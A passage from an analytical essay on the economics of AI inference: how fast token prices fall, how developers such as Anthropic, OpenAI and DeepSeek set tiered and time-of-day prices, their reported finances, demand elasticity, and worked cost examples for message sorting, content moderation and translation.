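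Chatbot Arena provides some evidence to the contrary. Its users ask their own questions and compare two models' answers, so a developer can't simply train on an answer key. The price of matching GPT-4 fell faster on this test than on the science questions. But people's preferences in a chat may be weak evidence of whether a model can do a job reliably.

Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could check nine of them for signs that models from some years did better than their general ability would predict. Six showed such signs, which is consistent with leaked test questions but doesn't prove that questions leaked.

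Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the distances between them. Zhu handled uncertainty about each model's capability in three ways. Removing the benchmarks reduced the estimated annual decline from 59% to 32% in one and from 53% to 30% in another. In the third, the effect was too small to establish. Nobody has made the same correction to the figure of 13 times a year.

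**Subsidies.** These figures measure prices, which can fall even if costs don't. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye, argued that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the decline is a subsidy. Epoch AI considered whether profit margins had shrunk, but found no clear evidence for it in 2025.

The open-weight results suggest that subsidies are not the main cause of falling prices. Hosts of these models have less reason to sell at a loss, yet the cost fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year among best-value open-weight models. Buyers benefit from subsidised prices, but a system that relies on them to be profitable could lose money if the subsidy ended. List prices can also differ from the average prices that businesses pay.

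The objection about useful work is harder to answer. GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a well-known milestone, is eight points above the 25% that guessing would score on its four-option questions. Even at very low prices, few buyers had a use for science answers that were wrong two thirds of the time.

High scores don't guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test in which none of six models met the organisation's standard for an employee on its own work tasks. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capabilities index. There is no price trend for work of that standard because no tested model has reached it. SWE-bench Verified is one of the closest to paid work among the tests with a measured trend, but its trend estimate is the least certain in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

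The price trend, even if correct, covers only the cost of inference. In the GDPval example, the expert's review made up nearly all of the cost, so a tenfold fall in the price of the model would reduce the total by less than 1%.

### How long a buyer has to wait

If a use costs g times what the buyer can afford, and the cost falls k times a year, the wait is:

months = 12 × ln(g) ÷ ln(k)

If the price falls by a factor of 5 each year, a tenfold gap takes about 17 months to close (12 × 2.303 ÷ 1.609). At a factor of 40 a year, it takes about seven and a half months.

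| Fall per year | Twofold gap | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 16 months | 54 months | 9 years |
| 5 times | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 13 times | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 40 times | 2 months | 7.5 months | 15 months |

For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year if the buyer will switch to whichever model is cheapest. The estimate of 40 is better treated as an optimistic case because it comes from one score on one test, over a period that ended in 2024. A buyer limited to certain suppliers may see a yearly fall closer to Zhu's factor of 1.7.

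The price of an ability also falls more slowly as the ability ages. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over an ability's first two years, in line with Roodman and Bye's figures, the price of a new ability takes about seven months to fall tenfold. At two years old, the next tenfold fall takes about 18 months, even if the rate slows no further.

To find the gap, the buyer needs the highest inference cost at which the use would break even. Rearranging the condition from the first section gives:

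affordable cost = p·v − h − (1−p)·L − F/N

In the invented example of sorting customer messages, the affordable cost is 0.75 cents per message. The more expensive model costs 3 cents, so its price would have to fall by a factor of four. That would take about ten months if prices fall by a factor of 5 each year, or four and a half months if they fall by a factor of 40. With half as many messages, the affordable cost is below zero, so waiting would not help.

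A buyer can also get better results for the same money. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a constant cost, the odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond roughly doubled each year among best-value models. A budget that bought 50% accuracy would buy about 66% a year later. On AIME, the same increase in time would take accuracy from 50% to about 90%. In the sorting example, an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth more than the entire inference bill, so better accuracy would help more than a lower price.

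The formula gives a smooth decline, but real prices fall in steps when new models come out, so the wait could be several months longer or shorter. The buyer also has to switch models to benefit, since existing ones rarely become much cheaper. Each switch means testing the new model on the buyer's own tasks and perhaps rewriting instructions. In the sorting example, the company spends $2,000 on inference over the life of the system, so a switch that costs that much would save it nothing even if the new model were free.

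## How developers set prices and how buyers respond

A developer that sells tokens at marginal cost never earns back what it spent on training. If it charges more, it loses every customer whose use is worth less than the price, including some who would pay more than it costs to serve them. Developers reduce this problem by charging different customers different prices, and the lowest of those prices largely determine which low-value uses are worth buying tokens for.

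### Why a single price falls short

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cost $500 million to develop and costs $1 per million tokens to run. Customers have three kinds of work for it:

- professional work, which needs 10 trillion tokens and is worth $40 per million
- office routine, which needs 50 trillion tokens and is worth $8 per million
- bulk work such as sorting messages, which needs 200 trillion tokens and is worth $1.50 per million

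| Price per million tokens | Work that customers buy it for | Tokens sold | Left after serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | professional | 10 trillion | $390 million |
| $8 | professional and routine | 60 trillion | $420 million |
| $1.50 | all three | 260 trillion | $130 million |
| $1 | all three | 260 trillion | nothing |
| A separate price for each | all three | 260 trillion | $840 million |

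No single price recovers the $500 million cost of development. The best one, $8, is too high for all the bulk customers, although they would pay 50 cents per million tokens more than it costs to serve them. With a separate price for each kind of work, the developer serves everyone and recovers more than the $500 million.

Price discrimination means charging customers different prices based on what they are willing to pay. This is hard because a law firm whose work is worth $40 won't say so if it can pay $1.50. Developers therefore make the cheap version less capable, slower or limited in volume, so that it appeals less to people with valuable work. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* points out that customers can't resell a token once they have used it, which helps developers charge different prices.

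### Model tiers, subscriptions and free access

The simplest way to separate customers is to sell several models. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. Claude Fable 5.2 doubles the price again, to $8 and $40. OpenAI's range is much wider, with GPT-6.2 Astra costing 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

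Outsiders can't tell how much of each gap is extra margin and how much is the higher cost of running a larger model. An older case suggests the margin can be large. In early 2025, DeepSeek priced its reasoning model R1 at 55 cents per million input tokens, 96% less than the $15 OpenAI charged for o1. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power rather than cost. R1 shows that a company could sell reasoning cheaply, but o1 may also have cost more to run.

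Subscriptions separate customers by how much they use. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which have higher limits, cost $100 or $200. At Fable 5.2's list price, $20 buys 500,000 output tokens. Subscribers whose usage would cost less than their fee at list price pay more per token than developers do, and heavier users pay less. The limits stop a business from running a large workload on a $20 plan. Anthropic charges large companies a monthly fee per employee, starting at $20, plus token rates for their usage.

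According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, in the first nine months of 2026 from usage-based sales, in which customers pay for each additional token. Subscriptions brought in another $6.9 billion. In the year to September, the largest customers, numbering about 11,900, spent an average of $2.2 million each, while about 40 million smaller customers spent an average of about $230. Some customers negotiate discounts, so they pay less than list price.

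A free tier lowers the user's price to zero, which makes even a trivial question worth asking. The developer still pays to answer it and needs something in return, such as advertising revenue or the chance that the user will later subscribe. OpenAI has started testing ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, one of its paid plans. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a tenth of a cent per user per week would add up to more than $50 million a year. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude.

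### Discounts for reused text and delayed work

Discounts on cached text and batch processing pass on some of the savings described earlier. Batch discounts also let sellers charge more for urgent work, which is often worth more to customers than work that can wait. Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models and specialises in batch processing, charges 18 cents per million output tokens for immediate answers from DeepSeek V4-Flash, and 9 cents if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

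DeepSeek began charging by time of day on 16 August 2026. APIYI's *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026), a notice from a reseller of model access, gives the peak hours as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. Off-peak rates are half the peak rates. According to the website *DeepSeek peak/off-peak price clock*, weekends are entirely off-peak.

The off-peak rate is a discount only relative to the new price, which is much higher than the old one. The table compares DeepSeek's earlier listed rates with the new ones in its *Models & Pricing*, with missing rates filled in from APIYI's notice and the price clock.

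| Dollars per million tokens | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.0028 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| V4-Flash, new input | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| V4-Flash, output | 0.28 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.0036 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| V4-Pro, new input | 0.435 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| V4-Pro, output | 0.87 | 1.98 | 3.96 |

Goedecke thought V4-Pro's old output price of 87 cents was close to the cost of serving the model. If that was right, DeepSeek now charges more than twice its cost even at night. But the old price may have been below cost, or the cost may have risen since.

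DeepSeek said it charges more at peak hours to allocate resources better and to encourage customers to schedule their work, according to APIYI (2026). Peak hours fall at night in the United States, so an American company pays the lower rate for its whole working day, while a Chinese company has to delay its work to get that rate. APIYI charges its own customers the peak rate at all hours, so they lose the discount but get a predictable price.

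For a low-value use, the difference between peak and off-peak prices can be too small to matter. In the invented example of sorting customer messages, each message uses 1,750 input tokens and 400 output tokens. On V4-Flash that would cost 0.13 cents at peak and 0.065 cents off-peak, both well below the 0.75 cents the company could afford. Waiting for the cheaper hours would save about $650 over a million messages, perhaps less than the company would pay an engineer to schedule the work.

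Customers can also switch to another provider. Doubleword charges less than a seventh of DeepSeek's peak rate for immediate output from V4-Flash, and about a quarter of its off-peak rate. However, Doubleword warns that its capacity for immediate output is limited, so it couldn't take on many of DeepSeek's customers at that price.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic published its finances on 26 October 2026 in a Form S-1, which companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, so Anthropic received $1.82 in revenue for each dollar of that expense.

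Gross margin subtracts only the cost of serving customers, but Anthropic's expense line covers more than that, so these figures don't establish a gross margin of 45%. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company as needing compute to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models. Sacra also warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, for the same reason.

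In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's projected figures for 2025, computing for R&D and inference together cost about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue, yet the gross margin was about 40%.

The compute expense includes training, so Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 was probably above 45%, unless serving customers involved large costs outside computing. Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher figure. If 85% is the gross margin on all first-half revenue, serving customers cost about $2.4 billion, and nearly three quarters of the compute expense was for other things.

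An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion, and Sacra reports a compute and infrastructure expense of $9.863 billion. Anthropic spent more on compute in those three months than in the first half of the year. The first-quarter expense and operating loss below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

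| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It said the short-notice compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. The donation charges are unrelated to the cost of a token. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and share-based pay, fell from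 19% to 15%.

According to Nolan, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If customers had used just as many tokens without these cuts, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. The cost of compute had a larger effect. At the second quarter's ratio of compute spending to revenue, the same third-quarter revenue would have required about $1.7 billion less spending on compute.

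Anthropic is replacing short-term capacity with long contracts. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and Sacra says $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September. The company also planned to raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees by selling about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

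Under these contracts, a developer pays for chips whether it uses them or not, so most of the cost of serving a token is fixed too. If demand fell short, Anthropic would gain from selling the idle capacity at almost any price, which would allow more low-value uses. If the chips are fully used, each token sold cheaply displaces one that the company could have sold for more.

OpenAI hasn't published equivalent accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited results for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

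OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026. The periods differ, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. But Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is also tripling each year, so its ratio of spending to revenue may not have improved much.

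A loss of this size means that customers paid well under half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, and investors paid for the rest. OpenAI's token prices may still cover the cost of serving them, since much of its spending goes on developing new models.

### Competition and the cost of training

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* measures competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The inference market's score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized companies to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% in 18 months.

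The study classes the market as moderately concentrated, but its concentration score of 2,086 would count as highly concentrated under the thresholds that US competition agencies adopted in 2023. The four largest companies have 81% of the market.

The study also finds a turning point in prices in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek offered its V2 model at 14 cents. It interprets this as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The timing fits, but the test can show only that the trend changed, not why. The reported p-value of 0.005 is also too low, because the date was selected for giving the strongest result and then tested as if it had been chosen in advance.

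Prices of cheap models halved every 13 months and those of mid-range models every 19 months, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. These rates track whatever models were on sale rather than a fixed level of ability, so they are much slower than most of those in the previous section. The flagship result is weak because a model must cost more than $5 per million input tokens to count as a flagship, so one that becomes cheaper than that moves into the mid-range group. The study also counts GPT-4 as a flagship in one place and as the start of the mid-range trend in another.

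The study compared training costs and prices across 18 models. On average, a model that cost 1% more to train had a 0.43% higher price, so ten times the training cost went with about 2.7 times the price. According to the study, this suggests that developers pass on only part of the cost and spread the rest over more users.

The evidence linking training cost to price is thin. The result is borderline statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.050 in the main calculation and 0.071 in a more cautious one, and training cost explains only 22% of the variation in price. A simpler explanation for the link is that larger models cost more to run as well as to train, and customers will pay more for them if they are better. Their prices would then be higher even if developers ignored training as a sunk cost.

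### From using more tokens to spending less

In spring 2026, many technology companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as they could, a practice called tokenmaxxing. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded token use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. Employees who are praised for using tokens and never see the bill have little reason to consider whether a task is worth its cost.

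Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company told ABC News that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In Wang's example, a company with 20,000 developers spends $200 a month on each, or $4 million a month. If that spending doubled every two months, it would reach $256 million a month after a year.

Companies began to cut back on AI spending. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta shut down their rankings of who used the most tokens in May and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Other companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Among businesses that use Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

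The top 1% of spenders on Ramp, who account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. They still spend about $7,200 per employee per month, roughly a third of what Huang suggested for an engineer.

How a company limits spending on AI affects which tasks its employees still use it for. A cheaper default model lowers the cost of each task and leaves employees free to use AI for small ones. Under a cap on each employee's spending, someone near the limit will stop using AI for the least valuable tasks first, even those worth more than their tokens cost.

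### What the price indexes leave out

Two indexes track the effective price, the average that buyers pay per million tokens. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that Ramp's index had fallen 48% by October, from a peak of $1.22 in late February to about 63 cents. Silicon Data's index had fallen 54%, from a peak of $2.07 in late May to about 95 cents. Roytburg's September article gives Ramp's peak as $1.15 in March, so Ramp may have revised its figures or averaged them differently.

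Developers cut prices during this period. OpenAI, for example, reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. A buyer's effective price can also fall without any change in list prices. Suppose a company buys half its tokens at $2 per million and half at 20 cents, for an average of $1.10. If it then buys only a quarter at $2 and the rest at 20 cents, the average drops to 65 cents, a fall of 41%.

Caching also lowers the average price. Chris Clark of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, told Phillips that longer sessions with agents had contributed to the decline because much of their input comes from the cache. Anthropic's effective price on Ramp was 90 cents in September, less than half of what it charges for new input to Sonnet 5.5, so cached input probably makes up a large share of those tokens.

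An agent can therefore lower the average price per token while raising the total bill. In the earlier example of an agent that rereads its history at a tenth of the normal price, the input for a 10-step task cost 23 cents, or about $2.10 per million tokens. The input for a 100-step task cost $9.52, but only 94 cents per million tokens. An index of effective prices would show the move to longer tasks as a price drop of more than half.

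Ramp's index covers only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic by American businesses that use Ramp's platform. Steve Hou of Silicon Data attributes part of the fall in token prices to customers moving from frontier models to open ones. That shift can't explain the fall in Ramp's index, which doesn't include open models. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open or Chinese models.

Silicon Data's index covers a wider range of models and gives more weight to those that people use more. It therefore reflects the move to open models, but it doesn't measure how much any one model's price has changed. A buyer who keeps using the same model may not save anything when the index falls.

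Neither index adjusts for model quality or for how many tokens a task takes. Zhu's index, which tracks the price of a constant level of ability, rose slightly from January to July 2026. Much of the fall in the other two indexes before August may therefore come from buyers' choices rather than from lower prices for the same ability.

### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

Whether a price cut raises or lowers total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% price cut raises usage by about 1%. If the new price is r times the old one and the elasticity is e, then:

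usage changes by a factor of r^(−e)

spending changes by a factor of r^(1−e)

When the price halves, r is 0.5:

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | falls 29% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | rises 41% |
| 2 | 4 times | doubles |

When prices fall, spending rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. To spend as much as before, buyers have to use 1.9 times as many tokens after a 48% price fall and 2.2 times as many after a 54% fall.

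The elasticity depends on which uses the lower price brings in, because low-value uses can add many tokens but little spending. In the example at the start of this section, cutting a single price from $40 to $8 adds the routine office work and raises total spending from $400 million to $480 million. A further cut to $1.50 adds all the bulk work and more than quadruples the tokens sold, but spending falls to $390 million.

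A price cut can increase buyers' total spending and still reduce the developer's profit. If a developer with a serving cost of $2 per million tokens cuts its price from $10 to $5, its margin on each million falls from $8 to $3. Sales have to double to keep revenue the same, and reach about 2.7 times their original volume to leave as much money for training.

People in the industry often cite the Jevons paradox when prices fall. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Applied to AI, the paradox is about total computing. If better software halves the chip time needed for each token and people then use three times as many tokens, total chip time rises by half. The paradox occurs only if token use grows by more than efficiency does.

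In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described a market in which computing costs were falling while total spending kept climbing. By October the evidence was more mixed. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that token use had kept rising in August and September while spending stayed flat, which had not happened before.

The two months of flat spending by businesses on Ramp are weak evidence of how demand responds to price, because usage was also growing for other reasons, such as better models and new customers. Spending stays flat as prices fall if the elasticity is exactly 1, as it would be for a company with a fixed AI budget. But growth from other causes could produce the same result. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the growth in demand for tokens at roughly tenfold a year, which is about 47% in two months. If these businesses had increased their usage at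 that rate regardless of price, a price fall of about a third would have kept their spending flat. Roytburg reports price falls of 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic between 1 August and early September.

Ramp's data also doesn't represent the whole market. Many of Anthropic's customers are outside it, and Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 23%, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. However, its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

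Demand for a single developer's models is more elastic than demand across the whole market, because a price cut also attracts rivals' customers. Kharazian said that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another within a month when a new model comes out. OpenAI could therefore gain revenue from a price cut that reduces buyers' total spending, though a rival that matched the cut would take away some of that gain.

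After the 80% price cut, OpenAI needed five times as much use of GPT-5.6 Luna to earn the same revenue. In the week to 18 August, the model ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed, while the much more expensive Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The ranking doesn't measure revenue, so it doesn't show whether the cut paid for itself.

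## Tasks that are worth little each

Much office and online work consists of tasks worth a few cents each, such as sorting messages, moderating posts, copying data out of documents and translating ordinary text. Answering routine customer questions is usually worth more, while people who use a free chatbot pay nothing. Because each task brings in so little, a buyer needs to know how much it can spend on inference before the task loses money.

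In the invented example of sorting customer messages, the average message brings in 4.75 cents, while failures, checking and set-up cost 4 cents. The break-even inference cost is therefore 0.75 cents per message.

At 3 cents per message, Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times the limit. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a small model for classification, summarisation and similar bulk work at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens. That model can process the message for 0.0375 cents, a twentieth of the limit. The previous version, Haiku 4.5, cost ten times as much per token. The cost of processing the same text fell by closer to a factor of eight, because newer Claude models split it into about 30% more tokens, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

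Other costs can use up the limit faster than tokens do. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so one search costs 1 cent, more than the 0.75 cents the company can spend on the whole message. An extra 1.35 seconds of a person's time at $20 an hour would use up the limit too.

### The price of moderating a billion posts

Anthropic's *Content moderation* estimates the cost of moderating a social media platform that receives a billion posts a month. At 100 characters each, the posts come to 28.6 billion input tokens. The model flags 3% of them and writes 50 tokens about each flagged post, which adds 1.5 billion output tokens. Anthropic puts the monthly bill at $3,610 on Haiku 5.5. The same tokens would cost $288,800 at Fable 5.2's prices.

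These counts leave out the instructions that accompany each post. Anthropic's sample instructions, which list 12 kinds of forbidden content, are roughly 200 tokens long, about seven times the length of the average post. They also require a short reply about every post, flagged or not. The second row of the table includes the instructions and an allowance of 15 tokens for each reply about a harmless post.

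| Monthly cost of a billion posts | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's token counts | $3,610 | $288,800 |
| With instructions and a reply for every post | about $31,000 | about $2.5 million |
| The same, with 20 posts in each request | about $6,000 | about $470,000 |

The last row follows Anthropic's suggestion to put several posts in one request, so that they share one set of instructions, and to ask the model to list only the violations. Anthropic warns that larger groups may make the decisions slightly worse.

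The highest figure for Haiku is 0.003 cents per post. At that price, the cost of moderation depends mainly on what happens after the model decides.

### When checking and errors cost more than tokens

If moderators spend five seconds on each of the 30 million flagged posts, their time costs about $833,000 a month at $20 an hour. That is 27 times the $31,000 the platform pays to run Haiku on every post.

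Some of those reviews will be wasted. Suppose 3% of posts break the rules, and the model catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of harmless posts. It then flags 38.2 million posts, of which 9.7 million, about a quarter, are harmless. A 1% error rate produces this many false flags because harmless posts are much more common than posts that break the rules. Reviewing the false flags alone would cost about $269,000.

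In this example, Haiku makes 11.2 million errors a month, including 1.5 million missed violations. Even if the better model, Fable, made none, it would be worth its price only if the average error cost the platform more than about 22 cents. With 20 posts in each request, the threshold drops to about 4 cents. Wrongly hiding a joke probably costs less than that, but missing a threat of violence can cost far more.

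The table below compares token prices with the cost of a worker's time for other common tasks. The token counts are assumptions and include no hidden reasoning, and the prices include no discounts. The last two columns show how much of a worker's time the same money buys at $20 an hour.

| Task | Input and output tokens | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Worker's time, Haiku | Worker's time, Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
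| Sort a message | 1,750 and 400 | 0.04 cents | 3.0 cents | 0.07 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Extract data from a document | 2,500 and 200 | 0.04 cents | 2.8 cents | 0.06 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Translate a 500-word page | 700 and 800 | 0.05 cents | 3.8 cents | 0.08 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Handle a customer's question over several turns | 50,000 and 3,000 | 0.65 cents | 52 cents | 1.2 seconds | 94 seconds |

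Paying a person to read through the translated page for two minutes costs 67 cents, 18 times the price of the translation on Fable and about 1,400 times the price on Haiku. Machine translation of ordinary text is therefore cheap mainly when nobody checks it. Unchecked translation suits a reader who wants the gist of a foreign review, but a wrong dosage on a medicine label could cost more than the company saved on all its other translations.

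The sorting example favors people over AI by assuming that a person would have sorted every message correctly. If people also missorted 5% of messages, with the same consequences, errors would cost the same either way, and the break-even inference cost would rise from 0.75 cents to 2 cents. A company that has never measured its employees' mistakes can easily demand more accuracy from a model than it needs.

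### Why low wages raise the bar

When AI replaces a person's work, the value of a result is the pay it saves. Checking and repairs often take human time too. If w is the cost of a second of work, the condition from the first section becomes:

gain = w × (p·t − s − (1−p)·r) − c − F/N

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, s is the time spent checking each output, and r is the extra time needed to repair a failure. Lower wages reduce everything in the first part of the formula, but the inference cost, c, stays the same because developers charge the same token prices in most countries.

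At $20 an hour, the values in the sorting example equal 9 seconds of work for the task, 1.8 for checking and 36 for a repair. The model therefore saves 4.95 seconds per message on average. The next table compares the United States with the Philippines, using illustrative round wages of $20 and $3 an hour.

| Per message | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a correct result | 5 cents | 0.75 cents |
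| Left after checking and failures | 2.75 cents | 0.41 cents |
| Break-even inference cost, after 2 cents for set-up | 0.75 cents | below zero |
| Messages needed to repay the set-up cost on Haiku 5.5 | 740,000 | 5.3 million |

With a million messages, the Philippine company would lose money even if inference were free. With ten million, the set-up cost would fall to 0.2 cents per message, and using Haiku would be profitable, but using GPT-6.2 Sol, at 0.75 cents, would not. Hiring local engineers might reduce the set-up cost and narrow the difference between the countries.

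AI is even harder to justify for a company that answers American customers from the Philippines, because customers react to a mistake the same way whatever the clerk is paid. If each failure still cost 20 cents and the clerks made no mistakes, the Philippine figure in the second row would be negative before any spending on tokens or set-up.

AI prices can be compared directly with wages for telephone work. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for an active conversation with its voice model GPT-Live and 2 cents a minute on standby. The models and tools behind the conversation cost extra. The active rate works out to $3 an hour, the same as the assumed Philippine wage, while a worker at $20 an hour costs 33 cents a minute. People are also paid while they wait for calls, so a Philippine agent who talks for 60% of a shift costs a little over 8 cents per minute of conversation. The AI's price advantage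 over that agent is small enough that a modest difference in quality could cancel it.

### Paid puzzles as a test

Economists often study effort by paying people to solve tedious puzzles online. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight types of these puzzles to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model received written instructions and a screenshot, and tried each type 20 times. Only exactly correct answers counted.

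| Puzzle | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers | 100% |
| Find two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decode a string using a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Read distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copy a string of symbols and spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table | 27.2% |
| Solve a small sudoku | 25.0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 78% accuracy across the eight puzzles at an average cost of 3 cents per 20 attempts, or about 0.15 cents per attempt and 0.19 cents per correct answer. The most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 82.5% for less than 25 cents per 20 attempts.

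Belotti and colleagues assumed that a participant would earn 25 cents for each correct answer. At that rate, every model made a profit, from $2.66 to $3.92 per 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 made the largest profit, but only about 5 cents more than Flash-Lite. If the pay fell below about 20 cents an answer, Flash-Lite would be more profitable, because GPT-5.4's extra accuracy would no longer cover its extra cost of almost a cent per attempt.

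Participants in online experiments are paid, so the study shows that they could profit by having a model do at least this kind of work. The researcher who pays them would lose the evidence of human effort that the experiment was meant to produce.

The puzzles are a poor guide to most other paid work, because a computer marks the answers for free and a participant who gets one wrong loses only the payment for it. In the sorting example, a model with 78% accuracy would lose the company about 3.7 cents per message, even at Flash-Lite's 0.15 cents for inference. The 25 cents also doesn't measure what the answers are worth, since a few lines of ordinary code could add the numbers or count the zeros.

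The low scores may also understate what models can do. Belotti and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, and counted longer ones as wrong, so some models might have solved more sudokus with a higher limit. The study used models from before April 2026, and newer versions usually did better than older ones. Promising the models 50 cents per correct answer made no measurable difference, so a buyer can't get better work by offering them money, though that might motivate a person.

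### Smaller models and shorter answers

The simplest way to reduce inference costs is to use the smallest model that does the job well enough. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), after a price cut in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could match a year-old frontier model at roughly 6% of the older cost per task. That is about a 17-fold fall, somewhat faster than the 13-fold yearly decline Roodman measured. OpenAI had an interest in a flattering comparison, and Luna may not match the older models on a particular company's messages even if it does on average.

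Belotti and colleagues found that each company's best mid-tier model scored 4 to 14 percentage points below its best top-tier one. At 25 cents per error, as in the sorting example, a loss of that size would cost 1 to 3.5 cents per message. Switching from Fable to Haiku saves just under 3 cents per message, so the switch would be worthwhile at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end.

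Distillation can produce a small model for one narrow job, but the training adds to the set-up cost, so it makes sense only at high volume. It has also become harder with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI no longer accepts new users for fine-tuning, which means training a model on a customer's own examples.

Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were increasingly using two mid-range models, OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. Some of these companies may have found the small models inadequate, while others may have chosen one default model for all their work.

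Shorter answers reduce the cost without changing the size of the model. In the moderation example, writing a 50-token explanation for all billion posts instead of only the flagged ones would raise the cost of Haiku's output from $750 to $25,000.

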